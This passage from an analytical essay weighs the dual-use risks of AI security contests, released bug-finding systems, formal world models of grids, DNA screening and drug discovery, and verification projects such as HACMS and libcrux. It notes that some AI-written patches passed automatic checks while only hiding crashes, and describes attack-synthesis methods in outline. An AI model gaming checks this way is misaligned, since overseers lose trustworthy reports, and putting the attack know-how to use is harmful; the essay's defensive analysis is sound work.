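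The contest therefore did little to raise AI's underlying ability to find flaws. AI companies had built that ability for their own reasons, and the teams paid to use it. The teams added the software that divides up the work, confirms results and controls costs. Even that software was getting easier to make. The fourth-placed team, Fuzzing Brain, had AI write more than 90% of its code.

Zhang and colleagues had two people review the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 20 were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others broke something else. The finalists' patching accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. "This input no longer crashes the program" is a weak specification of a repair, for the same reason that "the output is in order" was a weak specification of sorting. In a contest of this kind, a machine can check the attack inputs, which are the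 most dangerous product, much more reliably than the patches, which are the most useful.

Formal verification could narrow that gap. If a project had a specification of what its code should do, entrants would have to prove that their patches met it, and could not pass by stopping just one crash. The contest's scoring did not require such proofs.

### Telling the maintainers

The semifinal produced one real flaw, in a database engine, and DARPA (2024) says SQLite's developers learned of it through their own reporting procedure. The final produced enough real flaws that checking them required a separate operation. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, describes how the fund brought in the security firm Ada Logics to check each finding before any maintainer heard about it. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct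 flaws, of which the systems had patched 12, so the total of 18 announced at the ceremony was an early count.

Many of the 27 flaws were less useful to an attacker than the term "real-world flaw" suggests. Projects had already fixed some of them by the time the engineers looked. Others fell outside what the project treats as a security problem. The Apache POI project, whose software reads office documents, warns users to expect any kind of error when they process a file, so a file that causes an error is not a new finding. Counting every reproducible crash will overstate both a contest's benefits and its risks.

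The organisers kept the details of unpatched flaws out of the published data and planned to release the contest's challenges and logs only after telling the maintainers. But knowledge of the flaws could still get out through test harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test. Some teams gave theirs to projects before Ada Logics had finished checking. Woeste thinks these harnesses probably led the projects to the same bugs, which would explain why some fixes arrived before the reports. The early fixes were a good outcome, but an open-source project's harness is usually public, and anyone could have run it.

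Releasing the systems raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Four of the seven became public on the day DARPA announced the results, while maintainers were still dealing with the flaws those systems had found. In principle, someone could have downloaded one for free, run it on the same projects and found some of the same flaws, so keeping those flaws secret gave less protection.

### Releasing the systems

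Teams had to agree to publish their systems before they could accept prizes or compete in the final, and all seven did so.

For a while, publication made little practical difference. Chin and colleagues examined the seven systems more than half a year later and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The code relied on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. This assessment may be a little harsh, since their survey lists standalone versions of three systems and a guide to running a fourth locally. Several of the researchers also belong to Georgia Tech, a member of Team Atlanta, and were presenting their own solution.

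That solution, OSS-CRS, is a free framework that runs such systems on one machine. Moving each of three parts of the winning system into it took about one to four person-days. The researchers ran the resulting system on eight open-source projects, with a model budget of $50 per campaign and a limit of 24 hours per project, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high severity. By the time of publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed one more. The framework can now cover more than 1,000 projects without special preparation for each.

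Chin and colleagues built their framework so that researchers and maintainers could finally use what DARPA had paid for, and it does help them. But the original releases had been hard for attackers to use too, and the framework reduces that difficulty for everyone. The first three parts they moved to it all find flaws. They also added a separate patching component, which they wrote around a Claude agent.

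Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that insights into these systems could help people build malicious tools, but they argue that the systems also repair the flaws they find, which lets defenders patch before attackers can strike. This argument holds for a maintainer who uses both the bug-finding and patching components, but the modular design makes it easy for an attacker to leave out the patching.

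### What defenders have done since

The finalists themselves have used the systems most. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to teams that found and fixed flaws in important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and DARPA had paid out $830,000.

Some teams have found more flaws on their own. FuzzingBrain reports 62 new flaws in 26 projects, with 43 confirmed by maintainers and 36 already patched. Woeste adds 22 from 42-b3yond-6ug, 12 of them in or around the Linux kernel, and 25 that Team Atlanta found with OSS-CRS. These totals may overlap with DARPA's, so adding them together could count some flaws twice. Even so, the AI Cyber Challenge is unusual among AI contests because outsiders have confirmed a good part of its benefit.

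Other defenders have been slower. Theori has turned its system into a commercial product called Xint, but a researcher at the company told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the tool would work in their environment, and others couldn't get permission to use it. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a project with the American health department, but it had to build an entirely new system because the contest had supplied source code, and devices usually come without it.

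The OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body for open-source security, has taken over the upkeep of two of the tools. This upkeep gives ordinary maintainers a better chance of using them, because free software soon stops working if nobody maintains it. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced the arrival of OSS-CRS in April.

There is much less evidence about attackers. None of these accounts mentions a crime committed with a finalist's system. This is mildly reassuring, since the systems have been public for a year, but criminals don't publish their methods, and an investigator who found a flaw in a victim's software could rarely tell which tool had discovered it. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage if they had access to the same data. Attackers have that access when the software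 is open source.

### What a contest system adds to a general model

General models have changed the comparison since the final. Anthropic announced in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious flaws in software, and OpenAI introduced a similar tool. Neither company needed a contest to develop these abilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the former finalists were unimpressed, and Theori's researcher said of such abilities that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now".

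He has a point, but if general models can already do most of this work, an attacker with access to a good one gains little from a contest system published in 2025. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, a plain coding agent with an older model could already write about half of the patches, which suggests the same. An attacker who wanted the surrounding software could also ask a coding model to build it, as Fuzzing Brain did.

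Contest systems can't give attackers access to models that AI companies have withheld, but they may still help attackers get more out of the weaker models that anyone can use. Trail of Bits came second without the most expensive reasoning models, which it avoided because it believed mid-priced ones suffice once experts have broken the problem into pieces. OSS-CRS can also work with models that users host on their own machines, where AI companies can't refuse requests or close accounts.

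Cost may also matter. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model without noticing and end up with bugs of little value, whereas the contest systems stay within a budget. Brunson has an interest in this comparison because his company makes one of those systems. If he is right, attackers could save money too, but the saving would matter most to people with little money, including most open-source maintainers and some criminals, and less to the intelligence services of large states.

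Nobody seems to have measured how much advantage a finalist's system still has over a plain coding agent. A researcher could run the same model in both, with the same budget and on the same unfamiliar projects, and count the confirmed flaws each one finds. If they did equally well, the open release of the finalist's system would add almost nothing for attackers. If the finalist's system found many more flaws using a freely available model, the release would have given attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. The researcher would have to repeat the test with each generation of models, and the difference would probably shrink.

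On present evidence, the AI Cyber Challenge seems to have given attackers fairly little, because the flaws went to maintainers first and the ability to find them came mostly from models that were improving anyway. But a prize that paid for full break-ins, or that published its demonstrations along with its results, would probably help attackers much more.

### The hazard of running the contest

A contest can also do harm while it is running, before anyone publishes anything. Its organisers run systems designed to break software, and the rules forbid people to intervene. One mistake in the setup could let those systems reach other people's software.

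As a precaution in 2016, the finalists' systems ran on 15 air-gapped supercomputers while eight referees watched the output, according to the U.S. Department of War. The machines had no connection to any outside network, so an exploit could not escape over one.

The 2025 finalists could not be air-gapped, because they depended on commercial models that run on the companies' own computers. The organisers put each system in an isolated network and let it reach only the contest's interface, the components needed to build the software, and the language models. This arrangement is sensible, but unlike an air gap, it works only if each permitted connection does what the organisers think it does.

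Autonomous systems also malfunction. Lacrosse, which finished last, produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The team only lost points in the contest, but a system that behaved the same way towards a live service could have knocked it offline, even though nobody had told the system to attack.

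## Whether formal models of hazardous systems reveal how to cause harm

A safety proof about a water system or a virus has to start from a mathematical description of it, and a reader may be able to learn from that description how to do damage. This danger is less obvious than that of an exploit.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why a gatekeeper needs a world model that links a controller's commands to their outcomes. Without one, a proof can cover only the controller's inputs and outputs. It can show, for instance, that a small error in a sensor reading never causes a large change in the controller's commands, but it can't show whether a command hurts anybody, because that depends on what happens outside the controller. The gatekeeper also needs a definition of harm, so that the proof has something to rule out. In Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA, modellers would define a condition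 such as "injured" in the same language as the physics, and the finished models would cover "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm".

An attacker would also want the world model and the definition of harm. The model predicts what each action does, and an attacker could treat the definition as a goal instead of a prohibition. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure setting because success there "would substantially facilitate AI misuse". A method that can train a controller to meet any specification will also work for a harmful one.

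### A tank with a pump

A small example shows how much a proof reveals. The water level in a tank must stay between 0 and 10 units for five hours. A pump adds up to 1 unit an hour, and customers draw between 0 and 2 units an hour. The controller runs the pump at full power until the tank is full, then pumps only enough to replace what customers draw.

The tank can't overflow under this rule, so the danger is that it runs dry. At worst, customers draw 2 units every hour and the pump puts 1 back, so the tank loses 5 units in five hours. Starting levels of 5 to 10 are therefore safe whatever the customers do, but no controller can guarantee safety if the tank starts below 5.

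The certificate is the part that proves this without anyone having to try every pattern of demand. If x is the level and t is the number of hours that have passed, the certificate is the inequality

x ≥ 5 − t.

The inequality means that the level is never less than the number of hours left. This is true at the start if the tank holds at least 5 units. The number of hours left falls by exactly 1 each hour and the level falls by at most 1, so the inequality stays true until the end, when it becomes x ≥ 0. Engineers call such a condition a barrier certificate because no behaviour the model allows can carry the system across it.

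Suppose the operator asks for a certificate for a starting level of 4. The solver can't find one and instead returns a counterexample, a demand of 2 every hour. Even with the pump at full power, the level falls from 4 to 0 in four hours, leaving the tank empty with an hour still to go. The operator learns from this to fill the tank higher, but an attacker learns to wait until the level is below 5 and then push demand to its maximum, and also how long the attack will take.

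Withholding the counterexample wouldn't help much, because the certificate already shows that 5 is the boundary. A certificate that covered only levels from 7 to 10 would hide the boundary, but anyone with the model could work it out in a minute. Withholding counterexamples protects more when finding them takes a lot of computing, and better provers will reduce that protection.

Even a gatekeeper that keeps its model secret and answers only yes or no leaks information. If the boundary between safe and unsafe starting levels lies between 0 and 10, an outsider could ask whether 5 is safe, then 2.5 or 7.5, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten questions would locate the boundary to within 10/2¹⁰, or about a hundredth of a unit.

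An attacker would still need a way to read the level in the tank and open a great many taps, or to get into the system that controls the valves. The attacker would also need a model that matches the real plant. Suppose the modeller left out a spare pump, and the true inflow can reach 1.5 units an hour. Maximum demand then drains only 0.5 units an hour, so a tank that starts at 4 units still holds 1.5 after five hours and the attack fails.

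Leaving out the spare pump did not invalidate the safety proof, because a tank that is safe with one pump is also safe with two, as long as the controller can switch both off. Cautious models of the kind Ammann recommends therefore help defenders more than attackers, because a safety proof carries over to the real plant, while an attack found in the model may not. This advantage shrinks if the attacker has lasting access and can keep trying attacks until one works.

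The proof's assumptions need protecting as well, because an intruder can learn from them what to break. The certificate assumes that the pump works. If an intruder switches the pump off, a tank that starts at 8 is empty after four hours, even though the operator has a valid proof that 8 is safe.

In the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's thesis, proof infrastructure would store certificates with the world models they certify and retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails. AI agents could then use the certificates and counterexamples in their next search. This design is sensible, but a thief who copied the database would find many of the attacks already worked out.

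### Attacks on modelled grids and implants

For more than a decade, researchers have used calculations like the tank's specifically to find attacks. *Hidden Attacks on Power Grid* (2014) studies false meter readings that a grid operator's own checks would miss. Its algorithm remains practical on large networks. It relies mainly on which parts of the grid connect to which, and doesn't need exact electrical values. The paper also studies how to mitigate such attacks, and finds that full protection would be very expensive.

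The later paper *A Learning Assisted Method for Uncovering Power Grid Generation and Distribution System* (2023) combined formal methods with machine learning. The researchers' software learned how a power system behaves, then generated sequences of false data that would push it into an unsafe state without setting off its detectors. They tried this on a standard test grid with 14 junctions and presented it as a design tool for finding weaknesses. They criticised attack methods based on learning alone because those can't guarantee that an attack will succeed or stay hidden. Formal methods can therefore give an attacker some of the assurance they give a defender, but only about the model of the system.

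In medicine, researchers have used the same kind of tool to find both safe and harmful device settings. *Synthesizing Stealthy Reprogramming Attacks on Cardiac Devices* (2018) used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find harmful settings for modelled heart implants. It cites earlier work that used the same kind of solver to find pacemaker settings that keep the heart's rhythm safe. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) pairs the two tasks in its title, and its references include attack synthesis for power grids, industrial sensors and computer hardware.

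It is less clear how much any of this would help a real attacker. In *Stochastic defense against complex grid attacks* (2018), researchers showed that they could quickly compute attacks on large, realistic grid models, but added that the viability of such attacks depends on the attacker's resources, particularly the ability to break in and remain undetected long enough to learn the system's data. The researchers needed plausible attacks in order to develop a defence.

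The two obstacles in the tank case also apply to grids, although the 2014 result weakens one of them, because a grid's layout is easier to discover than its settings. A contest that asked for controllers on a standard test grid would add little to what researchers have already published. If the organisers released an operator's own model, they would give away the data that the 2018 researchers expected an intruder to spend a long time collecting.

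### Screening DNA orders without publishing the hazards

Dalrymple and colleagues give several example applications, including a gatekeeper for the synthesis of DNA and related molecules. Its specification would reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic substances, and accept those that are good for human health. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, an AI system would have to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

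A world model that reliably predicted which biological sequences cause disease would be much more sensitive than a model of a tank. The tank model describes one site, and if it leaked, the operator could respond by adding a pump. The biological model would apply everywhere, and nobody could change human physiology after a leak.

Existing screening systems use a list of known hazards, which is simpler than a formal model. The team behind SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in late 2022, objects to making such lists public. They argue that adding a newly emerging threat to a public list in order to block it would also give potential adversaries a blueprint.

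SecureDNA therefore keeps both the hazards and the customers' orders secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The database contains versions of the hazardous sequences scrambled with a secret key. Several servers hold shares of that key, so no single server can leak all of it. These servers help scramble each order the same way, without seeing the order. The DNA manufacturer can then check whether the scrambled order matches an entry in the database, but it can't read the hazardous sequences.

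A query limit discourages outsiders from guessing what is on the list. This works better for a list than it would for the tank. Ten questions were enough to find the tank's boundary because every level above a safe level is also safe. Entries on a list have no such order, so each "no" rules out only one guess.

Sherman and colleagues analysed SecureDNA's protocols with a tool that looks for every essentially different way a protocol can run when an adversary controls the network. They found that the servers never established who was querying them, so under certain conditions an adversary could get around the query limit. They told the SecureDNA team, proposed a repair and checked it with the same tool. SecureDNA adopted the repair in version 1.1.0. The formal analysis revealed a way to attack a biosecurity system, but defenders found it first and made the system safer.

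The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most of the known hazards. Secrecy matters mainly for the few new discoveries that aren't yet widely known. Sherman's group still considers secrecy an important goal. Even if the SecureDNA team is right, a contest should not publish new entries. It would gain little from publishing them, because entrants could build and test a private screening system with harmless sequences.

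Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the openness that Dalrymple and colleagues promise. One benefit they claim for their approach is that regulators and other outsiders can inspect and dispute a specification, but outsiders can't do that if the list is secret. If somebody forgot an entry, the gatekeeper would enforce the incomplete list, much as the checker accepted a sorting function that returned nothing.

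In a version of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a claim without seeing the data behind it. A synthesis company could use one to show that it had compared every order with the approved list. The proof would not show that the list was complete, so a trusted group would still have to read the list.

### A toxicity score in reverse

The best-known case of someone reversing a safety measure involved drug-discovery software, not a formal proof. A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, the company prepared by reversing one function of its own software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it.

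Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that a company's drug discovery software produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours that scored above the toxicity threshold the company had set. They included known chemical weapons and some new molecules that might be more toxic. The software was similar to open-source programs that anyone could obtain.

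*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described the exercise to other scientists as a thought experiment that had turned into "a computational proof". It was a proof only in a loose sense, because the toxicity figures were predictions from a statistical model and nobody made any of the molecules.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, argued that the exercise showed very little. Anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew that a program for avoiding toxicity could seek it out instead. A prediction of toxicity also leaves out most of what matters in practice, including whether anyone could make the substance at a reasonable cost. Many drug candidates that look excellent in a model fail later for such reasons. He added that people who want chemical weapons have little need for new ones. His worry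 was that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hinder honest researchers without stopping a determined state.

He argues convincingly that the exercise showed that reversing a score is easy, but not that the results would work. However, his reassurance depends partly on the models being poor, and a gatekeeper for DNA synthesis would need a good one. If biologists ever had a model accurate enough to support a safety proof, someone who reversed it would get more reliable answers than the company did in 2022.

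How much a formal model reveals also depends on its output. A score ranks every candidate, so a search program can use it to find increasingly harmful ones. A counterexample is already a complete description of a harmful candidate. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which candidates are closer to causing harm. The designers of a gatekeeper for a dangerous domain could therefore have it refuse without giving a score or a reason, although this would make honest mistakes harder to correct.

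Lentzos said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work could be a useful starting point for policy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, has since published a report from its working group on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to an OPCW presentation (2026), the group's terms of reference covered risks and signs of misuse as well as ways AI could help inspectors.

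### Certified controllers in weapons

A certified controller could also cause harm without revealing anything, if it made autonomous weapons easier to deploy. Dalrymple's criteria for a good application include a need for high trust, in areas where unreliability is a serious barrier to adopting AI. Weapons fit that description, because a commander who can't predict what a drone will do has a strong reason not to use it. His list of possible applications also includes fully autonomous flight, and most of the work on keeping an aircraft stable would be useful to air forces as well as airlines.

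Defence agencies are interested in verification. DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether verified software components on a crewed helicopter could withstand attack, and the Pentagon adopted Mayhem after the Cyber Grand Challenge. Both efforts aimed to make software secure. They show that armed forces will use these tools, but not that a proof has ever persuaded anyone to give a weapon more autonomy.

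Formal specification also has a technical limit. A modeller can specify "stay inside this area" or "keep away from the ground", but "attack only combatants" is far harder because it depends on what individual people are doing. Ammann excludes such problems from her approach. A more likely product than a fully verified weapon is one whose flight is certified but whose choice of targets isn't. Buyers might then trust the whole weapon because of a proof about one part.

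The technology could also restrain weapons. The geographical limits that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI chips could apply to drones. They also note that verification helped countries to ratify several nuclear treaties, and proofs that rivals can check might support limits on autonomous weapons. When designing a contest, the choice of subject matters more than the method. A prize for certified drone flight would produce something that an army could adapt quite directly, while a controller for balancing a power grid has little military value.

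### How grids, clinical trials and pathogen screening differ

The models that a gatekeeper would need in these domains vary greatly in how much they could reveal.

| Domain | What the model describes | What a reader could misuse | What a misuser would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | How supply, demand and faults affect a particular network | Weak points and the conditions that lead to a failure | Access to meters or controls, and current data on the real network |
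| Clinical trials | Recruitment, dosing and the chance of detecting effects | Patients' data, or trial designs that are likely to miss a side effect | A regulator who approves a bad design |
| Pathogen screening | How molecular structure relates to disease | Knowledge of which sequences are dangerous, including recent discoveries | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials |

Clinical trials look like the safest of these, though even their models can be misused. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 300 people and a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000. Sponsors would normally use this calculation to make a trial large enough to detect the side effect, but a dishonest sponsor could use it to keep the trial small enough that the side effect would probably not appear. However, the formula is in standard statistics textbooks, and a regulator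 can repeat the calculation before anyone enrols. Patients' records are more sensitive, but organisers could replace them with invented ones.

Power grids are an intermediate case. Much of the danger lies in the details of a particular network, which organisers can leave out without making the control problem much easier. In pathogen screening, the danger lies in the general relationship that the model describes. Removing that relationship would leave the gatekeeper nothing to reason about, so a private list is the more cautious choice.

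Dalrymple wanted early applications to be in domains that scientists already understand well and can predict. This favours electricity grids over biology, which reduces the risk from the most sensitive models. But it also makes counterexamples found in the chosen domains more likely to work on the real systems.

These judgements may not last. Dalrymple's original plan included AI that extracts mathematical models from scientific papers and combines them. A reader with enough time could do this by hand, but a system that did it in an afternoon could turn public papers that might each be harmless alone into a model too dangerous to publish. The organisers of a modelling contest would have to check for this in the finished entries as well as in the data they handed out.

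## Whether verification favours defenders

Provers, flaw finders and world models all have harmful uses, and supporters of verification challenges mostly accept this. Their main reply is that verification is differentially defensive, meaning it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it helps both.

The argument that verification favours defenders starts from the fact that a proof can rule out every flaw of a given kind, whereas testing finds flaws one at a time. For example, a proof that a program never writes outside its memory rules out all buffer overflows, which are writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. This matters because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender who relies on searching has to find them all. The defender can also rewrite the code until a proof goes through, but an attacker has to take the code as it is. If AI makes proofs easy to produce,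 verification could spread from aircraft and cryptography to ordinary software.

The main example in Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use such models too, and it thinks defenders will lose any race to find bugs faster. In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, the non-profit Atlas Computing predicts that AI-assisted verification will shift cyber risks "strongly in favor of defense". Lin (2024) makes the same prediction in the same words in *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, but he was presenting a report written with Atlas Computing, so his opinion is not independent. At ARIA, the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's thesis makes cybersecurity the programme's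 first application because AI is getting better at attacks, which makes better defences more urgent.

All of these organisations have a stake in the answer. Galois builds verification tools, Atlas Computing wants more funding for the field, and ARIA is already spending public money on it. Their claims about AI-assisted verification may well be right, but they are mostly forecasts.

The claim that an attacker needs only one flaw is also a simplification. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. A proof that rules out one flaw can stop an attack that needs several, but if one flaw is enough, a proof that rules out most of them may not help much.

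### A model of flaws and patches

How much better tools help each side depends heavily on patching, as a simple model shows. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a system contains 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders patch a share r of their finds in time. A flaw is open to attack if attackers have found it and defenders haven't both found and patched it, so the expected number of open flaws is

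100 · p · (1 − r·p).

Better search tools raise p for both sides. The last column of the table shows the case where proofs have ruled out 60 of the flaws before anyone starts searching.

| Chance of finding a flaw (p) | All finds patched in time (r = 1) | Half patched in time (r = 0.5) | Half patched in time, 60 flaws ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 19.8 |

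If defenders patch in time every flaw they find, better search tools help attackers at first and defenders later. If they patch only half, the number of open flaws keeps rising as the tools improve. Better tools start to help defenders when p, the chance of finding a given flaw, passes 1/(2r), where r is the share of found flaws that defenders patch in time. Since p can't exceed 1, better tools never help defenders when r is 0.5 or less.

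Proof reduces the 100 in the formula. If p = 0.9 and defenders patch half of the flaws they find, ruling out 60 flaws cuts the number of open ones from 49.5 to 19.8. That is still slightly more than the 18 that were open when both sides had poor tools and nobody had proved anything. Proofs would have to rule out about 64 flaws to restore the starting position. AI is improving both flaw-finding and proving, so defenders could have many new proofs and still be worse off than before.

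The r = 1 column matches a model from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, who asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. Setting A and D both to p·N gives N·p·(1 − p). At low investment the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. At high investment the defender has found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in a model of ground invasions too, where a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole border.

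They derive this pattern partly from the condition that a flaw known to both sides is useless to the attacker. Slow patching breaks this condition, so the r = 0.5 column never reverses. They also assume that attackers invest in proportion to defenders, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in defence at all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit if both sides use similar tools and therefore find the same flaws. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the number left open is 100·p·(1 − r). This is zero if defenders patch everything in time, but 45 if p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, so similar tools give little protection to a defender who patches slowly.

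They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. They think automated discovery would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their code faster than new ones appeared. AI agents now write code much faster than people can review it, which makes it harder for defenders to keep up. Proofs written alongside new code would prevent some of those flaws, which searching can't do.

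In Galois' example, Mozilla's 423 fixes could mean that Firefox has thousands more bugs, or that its developers are starting to run out of bugs to find. Nobody knows how many bugs Firefox has, so the number of fixes alone doesn't show that defenders are losing. Firefox also updates itself on most users' computers, which puts Mozilla in a much better position than most defenders.

### What the HACMS red team could not do

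The best evidence for the defensive argument comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme that rebuilt the software of vehicles, including drones and helicopters. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme began by giving a red team, professional testers whose job was to break in, six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in all of the vehicles. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

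Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was memory-safe, that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks, again with all of the source code, but this time they couldn't get in.

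In the next phase, the researchers added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux, because designers can rarely replace all the software in a real vehicle. seL4, a small verified operating-system core, isolated it from the flight controls. The red team started inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera application mid-flight but couldn't break out of the compartment or affect how the aircraft flew. Boeing used a similar software arrangement in a helicopter big enough for two pilots, and the red team couldn't disrupt that either.

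This result is the best answer to the worry that one remaining flaw is enough. The testers already controlled the Linux compartment, so they didn't need any of the flaws it could have contained. A proof about the barrier made those flaws much less important. In the model's terms, a verified barrier can put many flaws out of an attacker's reach without anyone having to find or fix them.

The rules of the test limit what it can show. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. The proofs didn't prevent jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. Atlas Computing credits HACMS with resisting a red team that had physical access, but the programme's own account contradicts this. HACMS came closest to this in a final demonstration, where malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker or hidden in a camera could not make the helicopter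 leave its permitted area.

DARPA staff helped write that account, and six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure. But the comparison is fair, because the original vehicles had all failed a six-week test in which the attackers had the same kind of access.

John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, looked for faults in C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert, by testing them with randomly generated programs. He reported 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were only in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. He found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler he tested, but none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time.

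### Cheaper proofs for real software

Proofs like these took a lot of work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing the code, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving their proof tools. The cost of verification varies a lot, and Atlas Computing cites a project in which verified code cost only about twice as much as ordinary code. But few companies would pay even double without a strong reason.

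AI has started to reduce the work that verification takes, as the quick verification of Signal's protocol and EasyProver's results on industrial software showed. These results support the premise that proofs are becoming easier to produce, but they are weaker evidence that attacks will become harder, because neither project reported a test like the one in HACMS. ARIA's new security projects, in which a separate team attacks each verified system, could provide that evidence.

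A protocol proof also leaves a good deal uncovered. It normally assumes that the encryption underneath works, and Signal had trouble with exactly that.

### The flaws in libcrux

Part of Signal's encryption relied on libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs.

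One of the most serious flaws was in a message counter in hpke-rs that no proof covered. The counter could silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library would reuse numbers that must never repeat. With one common encryption method, this lets an attacker forge messages.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells security services and has its own interest in the dispute. Its account of the errors in the verified part is precise enough for others to check, however. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains one in a function that expands a compressed number x of d bits. The official standard requires

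3329·x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

A programmer can round a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so the right amount to add is half of that. The specification added 1,664, the right amount for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gave 832 (1,664/2).

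The running code was correct, so an attacker could not have exploited this error. A proof checker should have exposed it, because correct code cannot match a wrong specification. But the project's build settings made the checker accept that part of the proof without checking it. The same kind of setting hid a false statement in another module, where a proof relied on the claim that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both modules as fully verified.

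Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He accepted responsibility for one bug and pointed out that libcrux was a young library whose guarantees covered only the verified modules. He said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and invited people to look. Symbolic Software then published the specification and proof errors. Bhargavan had also said that every change to the code must pass full verification again. That is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's finding that no automated process in the project ever turned on the complete check.

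The company fixed several of the flaws that day, and Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with reporting some of them first. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had by then blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Under its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now issues a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

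Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the count to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and criticised Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a language for proofs. A mistake in such a translator could make a valid proof apply to the wrong program. Bhargavan agrees that users have to trust Hax, along with the Rust compiler and the software that checks the proofs.

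Cryspen's older experience is more encouraging. Bhargavan also worked on HACL*, a verified library that Firefox and Linux have used. It has about 245,000 lines of verified code, and its developers have found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around it. These are a developer's own figures, but they fit what Regehr found in CompCert. Code that has actually been through a proof checker seems to contain few of the flaws that the proof covers.

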